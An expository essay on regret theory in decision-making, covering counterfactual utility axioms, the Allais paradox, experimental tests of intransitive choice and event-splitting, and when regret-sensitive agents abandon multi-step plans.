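Adding one more axiom reduces the agent's preferences to ordinary utility. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between two descriptions that have the same decision, the same facts about the patient and the same probabilities for the outcome of that decision, but differ in what the other decision would have brought. Koch and colleagues call this irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. They prove that an agent satisfies all five axioms exactly when a utility that depends only on the decision, the patient and the realised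 outcome represents its ranking. The decision itself may still matter, for instance because one drug costs more. A stronger version of the axiom removes this dependence on the decision.

They also describe a weaker condition, under which an agent may care how good the forgone outcomes were likely to be, but not how they are correlated with the realised one. Its utility is then a sum of separate terms, one for each option's outcome. With two options, such an agent makes the same choices as some agent with an ordinary utility, but with three or more it can make choices that no ordinary utility reproduces. The condition also affects whether expected counterfactual utility can be estimated from data.

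### The $3,000 and $4,000 choices

Koch and colleagues test their framework on a version of the Allais problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that u(3,000) is more than 0.8 · u(4,000), and the second means that it is less.

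The second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both. Under the independence axiom, that common addition should not matter. But when separate draws settle the lotteries, the larger space contains more than prizes and odds:

| The $4,000 lottery pays | The $3,000 lottery pays | Probability, first choice | Probability, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $3,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
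| $4,000 | $0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| $0 | $3,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $0 | $0 | 0 | 0.60 |

One can write the last column as one sixteenth of the first choice and fifteen sixteenths of a remainder that depends on which lottery is taken. For someone who takes the $4,000 lottery, the remainder includes winning $4,000 while the other lottery pays nothing. For someone who takes the $3,000 lottery, it includes winning nothing while the other pays $4,000. Independence on the larger space concerns mixing the same description into both sides, so it does not apply to this pair.

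Koch and colleagues use a specific utility function from Bell. The agent's utility is the money it gets, plus 1 − e^(−λr), where r is how much more it gets than the other lottery would have paid and λ is its sensitivity to regret. They report that the agent makes both popular choices if λ is at least 0.003.

With λ = 0.003, the agent is so averse to regret that winning nothing when the other lottery pays $4,000 lowers its utility by about as much as losing $163,000. The aversion has to be this strong partly because the formula values every dollar equally, so regret alone must account for any departure from maximising expected money. The example shows that an agent with these preferences can satisfy the axioms, but regret this strong seems unrealistic for a person.

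### Back to prizes and odds

People usually ask for a ranking of lotteries, each described by its prizes and odds. Koch and colleagues examine two ways to derive such a ranking from a counterfactual utility.

In the *menu-dependent projection*, only the options on the current menu count. The agent uses a utility and a joint distribution for that menu, and picks the option with the highest expected value. Pairwise regret theory works like this. The resulting preferences can be circular even with separate draws. Suppose the agent cares only about the chance of ending up with more than the other lottery would have paid, and that each lottery pays one of three equally likely amounts:

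- a pays 2, 4 or 9.
- b pays 1, 6 or 8.
- c pays 3, 5 or 7.

All three pay 5 on average, but a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each in five of the nine combinations.

Koch and colleagues then show what would rule out such circles for every possible set of lotteries and every way of relating their draws. With two options on the menu, the utility must have the form

ũ(d; y₀, y₁) = u(realised outcome) + h(y₀, y₁),

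where h does not change if the two outcomes trade places. As with the proportional penalty on the cook's regret, the second term is the same whichever option the agent picks, so forgone outcomes no longer affect its choices. They present the result as a reformulation of the 2011 theorem by Bikhchandani and Segal and of later work by Giacomo Lanzani. Consistency on the larger space therefore leaves the theorem intact.

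In the *context-dependent projection*, the agent first fixes a list of relevant lotteries, whether or not they are all available. A single utility function and a single joint distribution over the whole list give each lottery a score, and the agent picks the highest-scoring option from any menu. This ranking is always transitive. If the list contains A, B and C from the original circle, and the agent treats all three alike, they get equal scores.

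The ranking can still depend on lotteries that the agent cannot choose. In one of Koch and colleagues' examples, a wins for certain and b wins with probability 1/2. The value of choosing b is b's chance of winning, but the value of choosing a is the chance that a third lottery, c, which is not on offer, would have lost. If c wins a quarter of the time, the value of a is 3/4 and the agent chooses a. If c wins three quarters of the time, the value of a is 1/4 and the agent chooses b.

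Independence for prizes and odds can also fail. In the version where c wins a quarter of the time, suppose the value of choosing c is 5/8. The agent then ranks a first, c second and b last. But b has the same odds as a mixture with a one-third chance of a and a two-thirds chance of c. Because the agent prefers a to c, independence requires it to prefer that mixture, and therefore b, to c.

### Russian roulette

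The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that counterfactual utilities can give nonsensical advice. In their example, as Koch and colleagues present it, a player must choose between a revolver that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. The utility function gives 1 for choosing the deadlier revolver and surviving when the safer one would have killed, but only 1/2 for the reverse. All other results count as 0. If the two results are independent:

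- Choosing the deadlier revolver scores 5/6 × 1/7 × 1 = 5/42.
- Choosing the safer one scores 6/7 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 3/42.

The player should therefore pick the deadlier revolver. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that counterfactual utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and expose the agent to money pumps.

Koch and colleagues reply that the axioms hold on the larger space and that the odd result comes from the particular utility. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or impose cash bail. Five sixths of defendants would avoid rearrest if released, and six sevenths would avoid it if given bail. If the two outcomes are again independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 1/7 of cases and causes one in 5/42. A judge who thinks it much worse for the state to cause harm by coercion than to fail to prevent it could reasonably choose release. They add that an ordinary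 utility can also rank the deadlier revolver higher if it assigns a large enough penalty to the safer one.

This answers the charge of incoherence, but it also shows that coherence requires little. The four axioms don't require the player to value survival equally under both revolvers, though pairwise regret theory does, because Q treats the two options alike. Since every gap here is the same size, a pairwise regret agent takes the safer revolver. The bail example also depends heavily on independence. If bail never caused a rearrest, it would still prevent a rearrest in 1/42 of cases, and bail would be the better choice under the same utility function.

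Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to put each option's survival probability into the utility function instead of the outcomes. The player then takes the safer revolver because 6/7 is greater than 5/6. Koch and colleagues object that several formulas give the same values when every outcome is either death or survival, but different values in between. One formula leads the player to choose the safer revolver, but another that matches the original utilities equally well leads to the deadlier one.

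They also show that the remedy breaks independence. Suppose the agent chooses option 1, which scores 1/2 if it gives the patient a higher probability of survival than option 0 does, and 0 otherwise. The agent prefers a case in which only option 1 would save the patient to a case in which only option 0 would. But a 40% chance of the better case and a 60% chance of the worse one still scores 0, because option 1 then has the lower survival probability. The agent is therefore indifferent between this mixture and the certainty of the worse case, whereas independence requires it to prefer the mixture.

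### Three treatments

Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud objected in 2026 that counterfactual utilities can lead to circular choices. Their example, which Koch and colleagues also discuss, has three treatments and six levels of health, with 6 the best:

- Treatment a leads to level 1 with probability 1/6 and level 4 with probability 5/6.
- Treatment b leads to level 2 or level 5, with equal probability.
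- Treatment c leads to level 3 with probability 5/6 and level 6 with probability 1/6.

Sawant and Stensrud imagine a physician who learns about treatments a, b and c from three trials, each comparing two of them. The physician prefers whichever treatment is more likely to give the better result. By this standard, b does at least as well as a, a does better than c, and c does at least as well as b, no matter how the patient's responses to the treatments are related. This circular ranking therefore does not depend on assuming that the responses are drawn separately.

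Koch and colleagues recommend including all three treatments in one decision. Suppose the responses are independent and a treatment's score is the expected number of other treatments it would have beaten. The scores are about 1.11 for a, 1 for b and 0.89 for c, so the physician prescribes a.

Suppose the hospital runs out of c. A physician who uses the menu-dependent projection compares a with b alone and switches to b, which beats a with probability 7/12. One who uses the context-dependent projection still counts c and stays with a. Switching to b seems odd because the physician had not chosen c, but staying with a means that an unavailable drug determines which of two available ones the patient gets. Sawant and Stensrud are right that pairwise comparisons alone cannot give the physician a consistent ranking of treatments, and Koch and colleagues are right that an agent can rank the full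 descriptions consistently.

### What the trader can still do

An agent that ranks fully described situations consistently, never placing one both above and below another, has a well-defined aim. It can average over its uncertainty and compare complicated policies.

The agent can still lose money to the trader. Suppose it has just swapped A for C. It holds C with A forgone, which is on the upper level of its ranking. The trader now offers B. If the agent keeps C, it will have C with B forgone, which is on the lower level, so it pays 30 cents for B with C forgone and returns to the upper level. It has paid the trader to reverse a loss that her own offer caused. She can do this again by offering A, and every payment is consistent with the four axioms. If the agent foresees the offer of B, it has a reason to pay her not to make it.

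The context-dependent projection protects the agent from this circle, because the agent pays nothing to move between A, B and C when all three count from the start. But the axioms for the larger space do not specify which options should count. If the trader offers a new option and the agent adds it to the list, the agent's ranking of the old ones may change, and it may then pay to swap one old option for another, though neither's prizes or odds have changed.

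The agent's own choices do not fully determine the larger ranking either. Koch and colleagues show that choices within one fixed situation reveal the utility function only up to a term that depends on the potential outcomes but not on the decision. Determining that term requires comparing different situations, as a government does when it can afford a policy in only one of two cities whose residents would respond differently. Someone choosing between A and B never faces such a comparison. Their choice shows that they prefer A with B forgone to B with A forgone, but not whether they prefer A with B forgone to B with C forgone.

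## Do people choose as regret theory predicts?

The Allais pattern is weak evidence that people choose as regret theory predicts, because theories without regret explain it too. Pairwise regret theory makes two predictions that most of its rivals do not. The first is that people will sometimes choose in cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and that cycles in one direction will be more common than cycles in the other. The second is that some choices will depend on whether one draw settles both gambles or each gamble has its own draw. Early experiments supported both predictions, but later ones have been much less favourable.

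### Circles in the predicted direction

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, gave 200 people 20 choices each between pairs of bets. Everyone held a sealed envelope containing a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. After the last choice, each person rolled a die to select one of the 20, opened the envelope and received whatever the chosen bet paid on that ticket. One set of three bets looked like this:

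| Bet | Tickets 1 to 30 | Tickets 31 to 60 | Tickets 61 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £8 | £8 | £0 |
| C | £4 | £4 | £4 |

For these bets, regret theory allows one circle: B over A, C over B, and A over C. Suppose £0, £4, £8 and £18 have utilities of 0, 1, 1.7 and 2.7, and Q(d) = d² for positive d. Then:

- B beats A, because 0.3 × 1.7² ≈ 0.87 is more than 0.3 × 1² = 0.3.
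- C beats B, because 0.4 × 1² = 0.4 is more than 0.6 × 0.7² ≈ 0.29.
- A beats C, because 0.3 × 1.7² ≈ 0.87 is more than 0.7 × 1² = 0.7.

A convex Q rules out the reverse cycle, because that cycle would require a large gap to count for less than the smaller gaps that make it up count for together.

Of the 100 people who saw these three bets, 16 chose in the predicted circle and 2 in the reverse one. Loomes and colleagues used ten such sets, and the predicted circle was more common than the reverse one in all ten. The difference was statistically significant in seven. Over the whole experiment, 98 people made only predicted circles, 19 made only reverse ones, 11 made both kinds and 72 made none.

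Nobody had to name a price, so overpricing could not have caused the circles. The design also dealt with an objection by the economist Charles Holt, who had suggested that people in such experiments treat all the questions together as a single lottery. Someone who did that would have no reason to favour either circle, because each gives the same chances of playing A, B and C.

### Circles or slips?

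Mistakes can produce one circle more often than the other. Someone who prefers C to B and B to A can produce the predicted circle with one mistake, choosing A over C, while the reverse circle takes two. In eight of the ten sets, the most common order of preference was C, then B, then A, so mistakes could create an imbalance even if nobody had circular preferences.

*An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty* (Birnbaum and Schmidt, 2008) illustrates the problem with one of the 1991 sets, in which 23% of people chose the predicted circle and nobody chose the reverse. The results would fit if 23% had circular preferences and nobody made a mistake. They would fit almost equally well if nobody had circular preferences and people made mistakes in 1% of choices between A and B, 9% between B and C, and 31% between C and A. When people answer each question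 only once, the data cannot show which explanation is right.

Birnbaum and Schmidt asked every question twice. If a person has a settled preference but answers wrongly with probability e each time, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). In a sample of California students, 73 out of 313 chose differently the two times they were offered A and B, which implies an error rate of about 13.5%. This estimate does not depend on anyone's preferences being transitive.

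They used a set that had produced 28 predicted circles and one reverse circle among 100 people in 1991. Bet A paid $10 on 40 tickets and $3 on the rest, B paid $7.50 on 70 tickets and $1 on the rest, and C paid $5 on every ticket. A second sample, of students in Hannover, faced these bets and also the £18, £8 and £4 bets, with the prizes in dollars. The table gives the number of people who chose each circle:

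| Sample and bets | Predicted circle: first time, second time, both | Reverse circle: first time, second time, both |
|---|---|---|
| 313 in California, $10 set | 25, 22, 2 | 20, 27, 4 |
| 103 in Hannover, $10 set | 6, 6, 3 | 7, 6, 2 |
| 103 in Hannover, $18 set | 3, 3, 2 | 2, 0, 0 |

The California results are consistent with everyone having transitive preferences. In Hannover, the error model estimated that 7% of people had circular preferences, in either direction, for the first set and 2% for the second. Both estimates are significantly different from zero. Birnbaum and Schmidt argue that the burden of proof is now on anyone who thinks more than 5 or 10% of people have circular preferences.

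Even before any correction for error, predicted circles were far less common in their results than in the 1991 experiment, and no longer clearly outnumbered reverse ones. Incentives were also weaker. Everyone in the 1991 experiment played out a choice for money, whereas only ten of the California students did, and the Hannover students got a flat €5. But weak incentives should make people careless, which would normally produce more circles, not fewer.

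Some circles survive the error correction. *Dominance and transitivity* describes a 2018 experiment by Butler and Pogrebna with eleven sets of three gambles, in which each gamble beat one of the others in two out of three cases. It notes that people who always chose the likelier winner would go round in a circle, but Butler and Pogrebna saw more circles in the opposite direction, the direction a convex Q favours. Birnbaum reanalysed the data with his error model. Butler replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* that the reanalysis generally supported his and Pogrebna's evidence of circles, although he remained agnostic about which direction they should take.

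### Splitting an event in two

The 1991 booklets displayed B's £8 prize differently depending on whether B appeared beside A or C, which should not have affected people's choices. Beside A, the prize occupied two boxes, one for tickets 1 to 30 and one for tickets 31 to 60, because A paid differently on the two groups. Beside C, a single box covered all 60 tickets. If people give a prize more weight when they see it twice, which researchers call an event-splitting effect, B will look better beside A than beside C. That pushes them towards choosing B over A and C over B, the first two steps of the predicted circle, even if they feel no regret.

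The usual explanation adapts prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In prospect theory, people judge prizes as gains or losses from a reference point and replace each probability p with a decision weight π(p). Suppose π(0.3) is 0.32 and π(0.6) is 0.47. If people weight each box separately, the £8 prize gets a weight of 0.64 (2 × 0.32) when split and 0.47 when whole. Splitting has no effect in the original theory because people first combine boxes that pay the same amount, a step the adapted version drops.

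Birnbaum and Schmidt always showed three boxes for each bet, which may be one reason they found fewer circles. But other experiments that controlled for splitting still found circles. Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, reproduced the original imbalance and concluded that event-splitting had not caused it. With the £18, £8 and £4 bets, the predicted circle was more common than the reverse one both in the original display (12.2% to 2.2%) and in a display that kept the splits constant (11.1% to 3.3%).

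Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, was not convinced, because different people had seen the two displays and the groups had answered one identical question quite differently. He therefore gave 80 people in Nottingham every version. He used three sets of prizes, so each display produced 240 sequences of three choices:

| Display | Predicted circles | Reverse circles |
|---|---|---|
| B's prize split beside A but not beside C | 39 | 4 |
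| B's prize split both times | 27 | 0 |
| B's prize whole both times | 24 | 3 |

Splitting may have added some circles, but many remained without it. Raising all the prizes by 75% made little difference. Humphrey concluded that regret, combined with sensitivity to how a problem is displayed, fitted the data best. However, his main analysis did not estimate error rates, and C over B over A was again the most common order in nearly every case. A single slip could therefore have produced many of the predicted circles. Slips less easily explain why the second row has no reverse circles, unless people made far more mistakes in some choices than in others.

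### The same prizes, lined up differently

Regret theory also predicts that people's choices depend on which prizes occur together, and splitting weakens the evidence for this prediction more than for the previous one. An experiment by Starmer and Sugden (1989) tested it using choices like the earlier ones between $3,000 and $4,000. It varied which prizes occurred together but kept each option's prizes and odds the same, and choices shifted in the direction regret theory predicts.

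Those experiments had not controlled for event-splitting. In *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects* (1993), Starmer and Sugden later tested splitting and alignment separately, and concluded that splitting had largely caused the apparent effects of alignment. The remaining effect of alignment was much weaker and not statistically significant. In *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* (1995), Humphrey confirmed that splitting was the main cause, whether or not people had complete information about the odds.

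The question returned with salience theory, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed in 2012. In their theory, people pay most attention to the states in which the options' payoffs contrast most, and give those states too much weight. Nobody has to feel or foresee regret. For choices between two options, however, the 1982 regret theory of Loomes and Sugden is mathematically a special case of salience theory, so both predict that the Allais pattern disappears when a single draw settles both gambles. Several experiments seemed to confirm this, but they repeated the old problem of changing the number of columns along with the alignment.

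Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, tested the prediction with 296 students in Beijing. In one of their three Allais problems, the riskier lottery paid 125 units of experimental currency with probability 33%, and the safer one paid 120 with probability 34%. In a companion choice, both lotteries also paid 120 in the other 66% of cases, so the safer one paid 120 for certain. The Allais pattern is to choose the riskier lottery in the first choice and the certain 120 in the companion choice.

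Half the students saw displays like those in the earlier experiments. A shared draw needed three columns and separate draws needed four, and the additional column showed the 125 prize a second time. The rest always saw five columns, with roughly these probabilities:

| | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier lottery | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer lottery, shared draw | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
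| Safer lottery, separate draws | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Each prize appears equally often in both versions, and only its position changes. With a shared draw, the riskier lottery pays slightly more than the safer one in the first two columns and far less in the last. With separate draws, it pays 125 more in the second column, where a regret-averse agent that took the safer lottery would feel the most regret.

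In the group that saw three and then four columns, switching to separate draws made the Allais pattern much more common in all three problems. In the five-column group, the effect was inconsistent. These are the percentages of students who chose the Allais pattern, minus those who chose the opposite pattern:

| Problem | Shared draw | Separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 16% | about 27% |
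| Second | 11% | 9.5% |
| Third | about 16% | about 3% |

The result for the first problem was in the direction regret theory predicts, and the result for the third was in the opposite direction. On average, separate draws lowered the rate by about one percentage point, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Adding the change in columns raised the rate by 34 percentage points.

Loewenfeld and Zheng also tested pairs of lotteries with the same average and variance, one with a rare high prize and the other with a rare low one. Salience theory predicts that people will choose the rare high prize more often when each lottery does well in the states where the other does badly, as an earlier experiment had found. With the columns held constant, in the pairs with the largest predicted effect, students chose the lottery with the rare high prize 53% of the time when the payoffs mostly moved together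 and 51% when they moved in opposite directions.

Alignment may matter to a minority of people. In *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026), Loewenfeld and Zheng used a task designed to classify people by how they respond to alignment. Overall, choices did depend on alignment, but in the opposite direction to what regret and salience theory predict, and a minority of participants accounted for the result. These participants behave as if the curve Q becomes flatter as the gap widens.

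*Correlation sensitivity* (2024), the registration for a follow-up experiment, gives two possible explanations. These people may have such preferences, or they may simply favour the option that is more likely to give the better result. This rule would also make their choices circular, as it did for the physician choosing among three treatments, but without any regret aversion.

### The Allais choices without regret

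If regret does not produce the Allais pattern, decision weights can. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, as in rank-dependent utility, the weight of a prize depends on its rank. To find it, take the chance of getting at least that prize and the chance of getting something better, apply the weighting function w to each, and subtract. Kahneman and Tversky's 1992 curve gives w(0.10) ≈ 0.19, w(0.11) ≈ 0.20 and w(0.99) ≈ 0.91. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has a utility of 1.4, and nothing has a utility of 0:

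- A scores 1, and B scores 0.19 × 1.4 + (0.91 − 0.19) × 1 ≈ 0.99, so the agent takes A.
- C scores 0.20 × 1 = 0.20, and D scores 0.19 × 1.4 ≈ 0.27, so the agent takes D.

Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 100% adds 0.09 to the weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.01, so an extra percentage point matters far more when it makes winning certain. The explanation also depends on the agent's utilities, because with these weights the agent takes A only if the utility of $5 million is less than about 1.47 times that of $1 million.

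Decision weights produce the Allais pattern whether or not the gambles share a draw. That fits the five-column results better than regret theory does, since even with a shared draw, the percentage of students who chose the Allais pattern was 11 to 16 points higher than the percentage who chose the opposite pattern.

Rank-dependent utility and the 1992 version of prospect theory cannot explain the 34-point effect of changing the display, because they give a prize the same decision weight however many columns it occupies. That effect was larger than the Allais pattern itself in most of the five-column results. The adapted 1979 theory can explain it, because it weights each column separately. If an experiment changes the columns along with the gambles, its results may therefore reflect how people read tables more than what they prefer.

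### Measuring Q

Another way to test regret theory is to measure Q directly. Han Bleichrodt, Alessandra Cillo and Enrico Diecidue did this in 2010, using a method that works even if preferences are circular.

It starts by measuring utility. For example, it finds the amount x that makes someone indifferent between two bets on a coin, one paying x on heads and $10 on tails, the other paying $50 on heads and $20 on tails. It then finds the amount y that makes them indifferent between y on heads and $10 on tails, and x on heads and $20 on tails. In both cases the utility difference on heads balances the difference between $10 and $20 on tails, so the difference in utility between $50 and x must equal the difference between x and y, whatever the shape of Q.

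Once the steps are known, the experimenter can vary the odds. Suppose one option is a single step ahead with probability 90%, and the other is several steps ahead with probability 10%. If Q is a straight line, the second option needs a lead of nine steps to be equally good. If fewer steps are enough, Q is convex. Bleichrodt and colleagues found that large regrets counted more than proportionally, even after controlling for event-splitting.

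This is the best evidence that Q has the shape the theory needs, but decision weights can produce the same result. Suppose someone feels no regret but treats a 10% chance of the best prizes as if it were 18%. They would be indifferent between the two options when the lead is 0.82 / 0.18 ≈ 4.6 steps. An experimenter who assumed regret theory would conclude that Q(4.6) = 9 × Q(1), and therefore that Q is steeply convex. Changing how the prizes line up would help distinguish the two explanations, because it affects regret but not decision weights. Loewenfeld and Zheng point out that measurements like those from 2010 do not include that test.

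### Learning what one missed

The clearest evidence for regret comes from experiments that vary which results people expect to learn. In work published in 1996, the psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier gamble that they found about equally attractive. Everyone knew they would learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some also knew they would learn the riskier gamble's result whatever they chose, and others knew this about the safer gamble.

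People tended to choose whichever gamble's result they were certain to learn, whether it was the riskier or the safer one. This spared them from learning the result of the gamble they had turned down. Curiosity would have led them to choose the other gamble, because they would then have seen both results.

Brain research supports a link between feeling regret and avoiding it. In 2004, Nathalie Camille and colleagues studied patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that is involved in emotion and choice. Patients and healthy people chose repeatedly between gambles and sometimes saw what the rejected gamble would have paid. Healthy people felt worse about a loss when the other gamble would have won, and they began to choose in ways that avoided this feeling. The patients showed neither effect. In 2005, Giorgio Coricelli and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers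 doing a similar task. Activity in the same region rose with regret, and the volunteers became more regret-averse during the experiment.

These were repeated choices with feedback, so they show that people respond to regret they have already felt. They are weaker evidence on whether someone facing a single choice weighs every possible regret in advance, as Loomes and Sugden assumed. Zeelenberg's participants did look ahead, and their behaviour is hard to explain without regret. Their choices changed with the feedback they expected, although the prizes and odds stayed the same, and expected utility and prospect theory don't predict this.

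But the original formula does not explain it either, because Q depends only on what the other option would have paid, not on whether the agent finds out. A better model would resemble the cook who throws away an unused egg unopened, or Krähmer and Stone's agent, whose regret depends on what its choice reveals. The evidence therefore supports anticipated regret as a motive more strongly than it supports a convex Q applied to every forgone outcome. Decision weights, event-splitting and ordinary mistakes can account for the Allais pattern and most of the observed circles without regret.

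## When does a regret-sensitive agent abandon its plan?

Most of the choices so far end once the agent picks an option, but many decisions take several steps, and the agent has to carry out a plan it made earlier. An agent that maximises expected utility with one prior and updates it by Bayes' rule has no reason to abandon its plan, because if the plan was best at the start, the rest of it is still best later. A regret-sensitive agent may face a plan reversal, in which the plan that was best at the start stops being best even though the agent could still carry it out.

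Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, traces these reversals to two causes. As the agent acts, it loses some of its options, which can change the benchmark. New information can also change how the agent weighs the states. Either cause alone can produce a reversal.

### When no reversal can occur

Suppose the agent has one prior p, and its choices do not affect the probabilities of the states. At the outset it fixes a benchmark b(s) for each state and never changes it. Let v(x, b) be the value of getting x when the benchmark is b. This function can penalise regret in any way at all. A plan f then scores

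V(f) = Σ p(s) · v(f(s), b(s)), summed over all states s.

Now suppose that before its second decision the agent will learn whether the true state belongs to some set E. The sum splits in two:

V(f) = [the terms for states in E] + [the terms for all other states].

The part of the plan that follows the news "E" affects only the first bracket, so the best plan makes that bracket as large as possible. When the news arrives, the agent drops the second bracket and divides every probability in the first by p(E). Dividing by the same positive number does not change which continuation scores highest, so the agent still wants to do what it planned. Losing options does not change this either, because the benchmark is fixed and the remaining plans keep their scores.

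The argument works for squared regret, the additive formula and Gollier's U(x, y), provided the function stays the same. Hayashi considers an agent that raises each regret to a power α and then takes the expected value. He shows that information alone causes no reversals exactly when the agent updates its prior by Bayes' rule and α never changes. A change in α can reverse a plan. With α = 2, the cook with the doubtful egg plans to leave it out, but cracks it after all if α has fallen to 1 by the time the pan is hot.

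Pairwise regret theory also adds up its comparisons state by state, so if two plans differ only in what they prescribe after event E, the agent ranks them the same way before and after it learns that E has occurred. But circular preferences may leave the agent with no best plan to begin with.

If an agent has one prior and a penalty proportional to regret, the benchmark cancels out of every comparison, so the agent keeps its plan even if the benchmark changes. An agent can therefore reverse its plan only if its penalty is not proportional or it has more than one prior.

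### When options disappear

Halpern and Leung use the example of a student with an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. She does not know whether the exam is easy or hard, and has no probabilities for the two cases. Each day of play is worth 4 to her. If the exam is easy, her preparation makes no difference to her result. If it is hard, two days of study put her well ahead of her classmates, which is worth 10, while no study at all leaves her well behind, which costs her 6. She follows Savage's minimax regret rule:

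| Plan | Exam easy | Exam hard | Largest regret on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| study both days | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| play, then study | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| play both days | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Her best plan is to play today and study tomorrow. She plays, and the next morning she has two options left. She has learned nothing about the exam, but she can no longer study on both days, and what she does now depends on whether that lost plan still counts towards the benchmark:

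| Option on day two | Largest regret if the lost plan is dropped | Largest regret if it is kept |
|---|---|---|
| study | 4 | 6 |
| play | 2 | 8 |

If she drops it, the benchmark for a hard exam falls from 10 to 4. She then loses at most 2 by playing again, so she puts off studying a second time. If she keeps it, she studies as she planned.

The student's original plan is a hedge, which appeals to her because it keeps her fairly close to the best result whether the exam is easy or hard. Once she can no longer get the 10, she has less to hedge against. No expected utility maximiser would choose the original plan, because if a hard exam has a probability of one half, each of the other plans scores 5 and hers scores 4, and at any other probability one of them scores even more. It matters that Halpern and Leung allow only definite plans, because tossing a coin between studying on both days and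 playing on both days would give her an expected score of 4 if the exam is easy and 6 if it is hard, which is never worse than her hedge.

The same kind of reversal can happen to an agent with a single prior. Hayashi gives an example with three options:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 2 |
| g | 4 | 1 |
| h | −1 | 5 |

Hayashi's agent also follows Savage's rule. The largest regrets are 3 for f, 4 for g and 5 for h, so it plans to turn down h and take f. After it has turned down h, the largest regrets are 2 for f and 1 for g, so it takes g. The agent also switches if it instead has one prior, on which the two states are equally likely, and minimises expected squared regret. At first f scores 6.5, g 8 and h 12.5, so it plans to take f. Without h, f scores 2 and g 0.5, so it takes g. An expected utility maximiser with that prior would prefer g both before and after turning down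 h.

Halpern and Leung prove that keeping lost options in the benchmark always prevents the agent from abandoning its plan if it learns nothing new. Their proof covers the weighted regret rule, and therefore minimax expected regret. With the same benchmark and the same beliefs, each plan's score stays the same over time. The agent later chooses the lowest score from a smaller set of plans, so its original plan still has the lowest score if it remains in the set.

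They also argue that an agent must consider lost options to avoid reversals in general. Suppose a second student was ill on the first day and never had the chance to study twice. Playing on both days is her best plan from the start, since its largest regret is 2, compared with 4 for studying on the second day. On day two, both students have the same options, payoffs and lack of information. If they consider only the options they still have, they must make the same choice, so one of them abandons her plan.

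This conflicts with consequentialism, which Hammond's argument for expected utility relies on. A consequentialist thinks the two students should choose alike because they face the same future. On that view, the first student made her mistake on day one, when she adopted a plan whose appeal depended on a result she was about to give up. But she could not have known then whether the exam would be easy or hard, and she wanted a hedge. Counting the lost plan makes sense if she wants her whole course of action to stay close to the best she could have done, but not if she only wants to do well from now on.

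Keeping every lost option in the benchmark also requires the agent to remember them all. Halpern and Leung suggest a compromise in which each option on the menu has its own weight, so that recently lost options could count differently from older ones. In the exam example, the student studies on day two if the lost plan keeps more than half of its original weight and plays if it keeps less.

### When information arrives

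An agent that keeps its benchmark fixed can still abandon its plan if it learns something and has more than one prior. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and covered it. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or take 0.45 for certain. A winning bet pays 1. The agent cannot split its stake or pick a side at random, either of which would give it an expected 0.50 whichever way the coin fell.

Before it chooses, it will receive a message. Someone has also tossed a second coin, about whose bias the agent knows nothing, and will say whether the two coins match. Let q be the probability that the second coin shows heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The chance of a match is

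½ · q + ½ · (1 − q) = ½,

whatever q is. But if the coins do match, the first coin shows heads exactly when the second does, so the probability that the fair coin shows heads becomes q. If they do not match, it becomes 1 − q. In both cases the agent goes from knowing that the probability is one half to knowing nothing about it. Statisticians call this effect dilation.

One of the two bets always wins, so the benchmark is 1 in every state, before and after the message. An agent that follows minimax expected regret has these scores:

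| Option | Worst expected regret before the message | Worst expected regret after either message |
|---|---|---|
| bet on heads | 0.50 | 1 |
| bet on tails | 0.50 | 1 |
| take 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

At the start, the agent's best plan is to pick a side and bet on it whatever the message says. Making its choice depend on the message looks worse. Betting on heads after a match and on tails otherwise amounts to a bet on the second coin, with a worst expected regret of 1. But when the message arrives, the agent takes the 0.45 instead. It does this after either message, "match" or "no match", so it knows in advance that it will drop the bet.

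No single one of the agent's priors would justify taking the sure sum of 0.45. After a match, heads wins with probability q and tails with probability 1 − q, and one of these is always at least one half. The agent still takes the sure sum because the prior least favourable to heads has q = 0, and the prior least favourable to tails has q = 1.

Weighting the priors does not help. Every prior gave each message a probability of one half, so weights that start equal stay equal after either message. Halpern and Leung describe a version of the exam problem with the same structure. The student will find out overnight whether the exam is hard or easy. She plans to study on the second day, but prefers to play after learning either answer.

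### Rectangular sets of priors

A condition on the set of priors, called rectangularity, rules out reversals of this kind. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider used it in 2003 for agents that maximise their worst expected utility, and Hayashi shows that it does the same job for minimax expected regret. It depends on which messages the agent might receive. Take the probabilities of the messages from one prior in the set, p₁. Take the updated probabilities after E from another prior, p₂, and those after "not E" from a third, p₃. Combine them:

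- p(s) = p₁(E) · p₂(s given E), if s is in E.
- p(s) = p₁(not E) · p₃(s given not E), if s is not in E.

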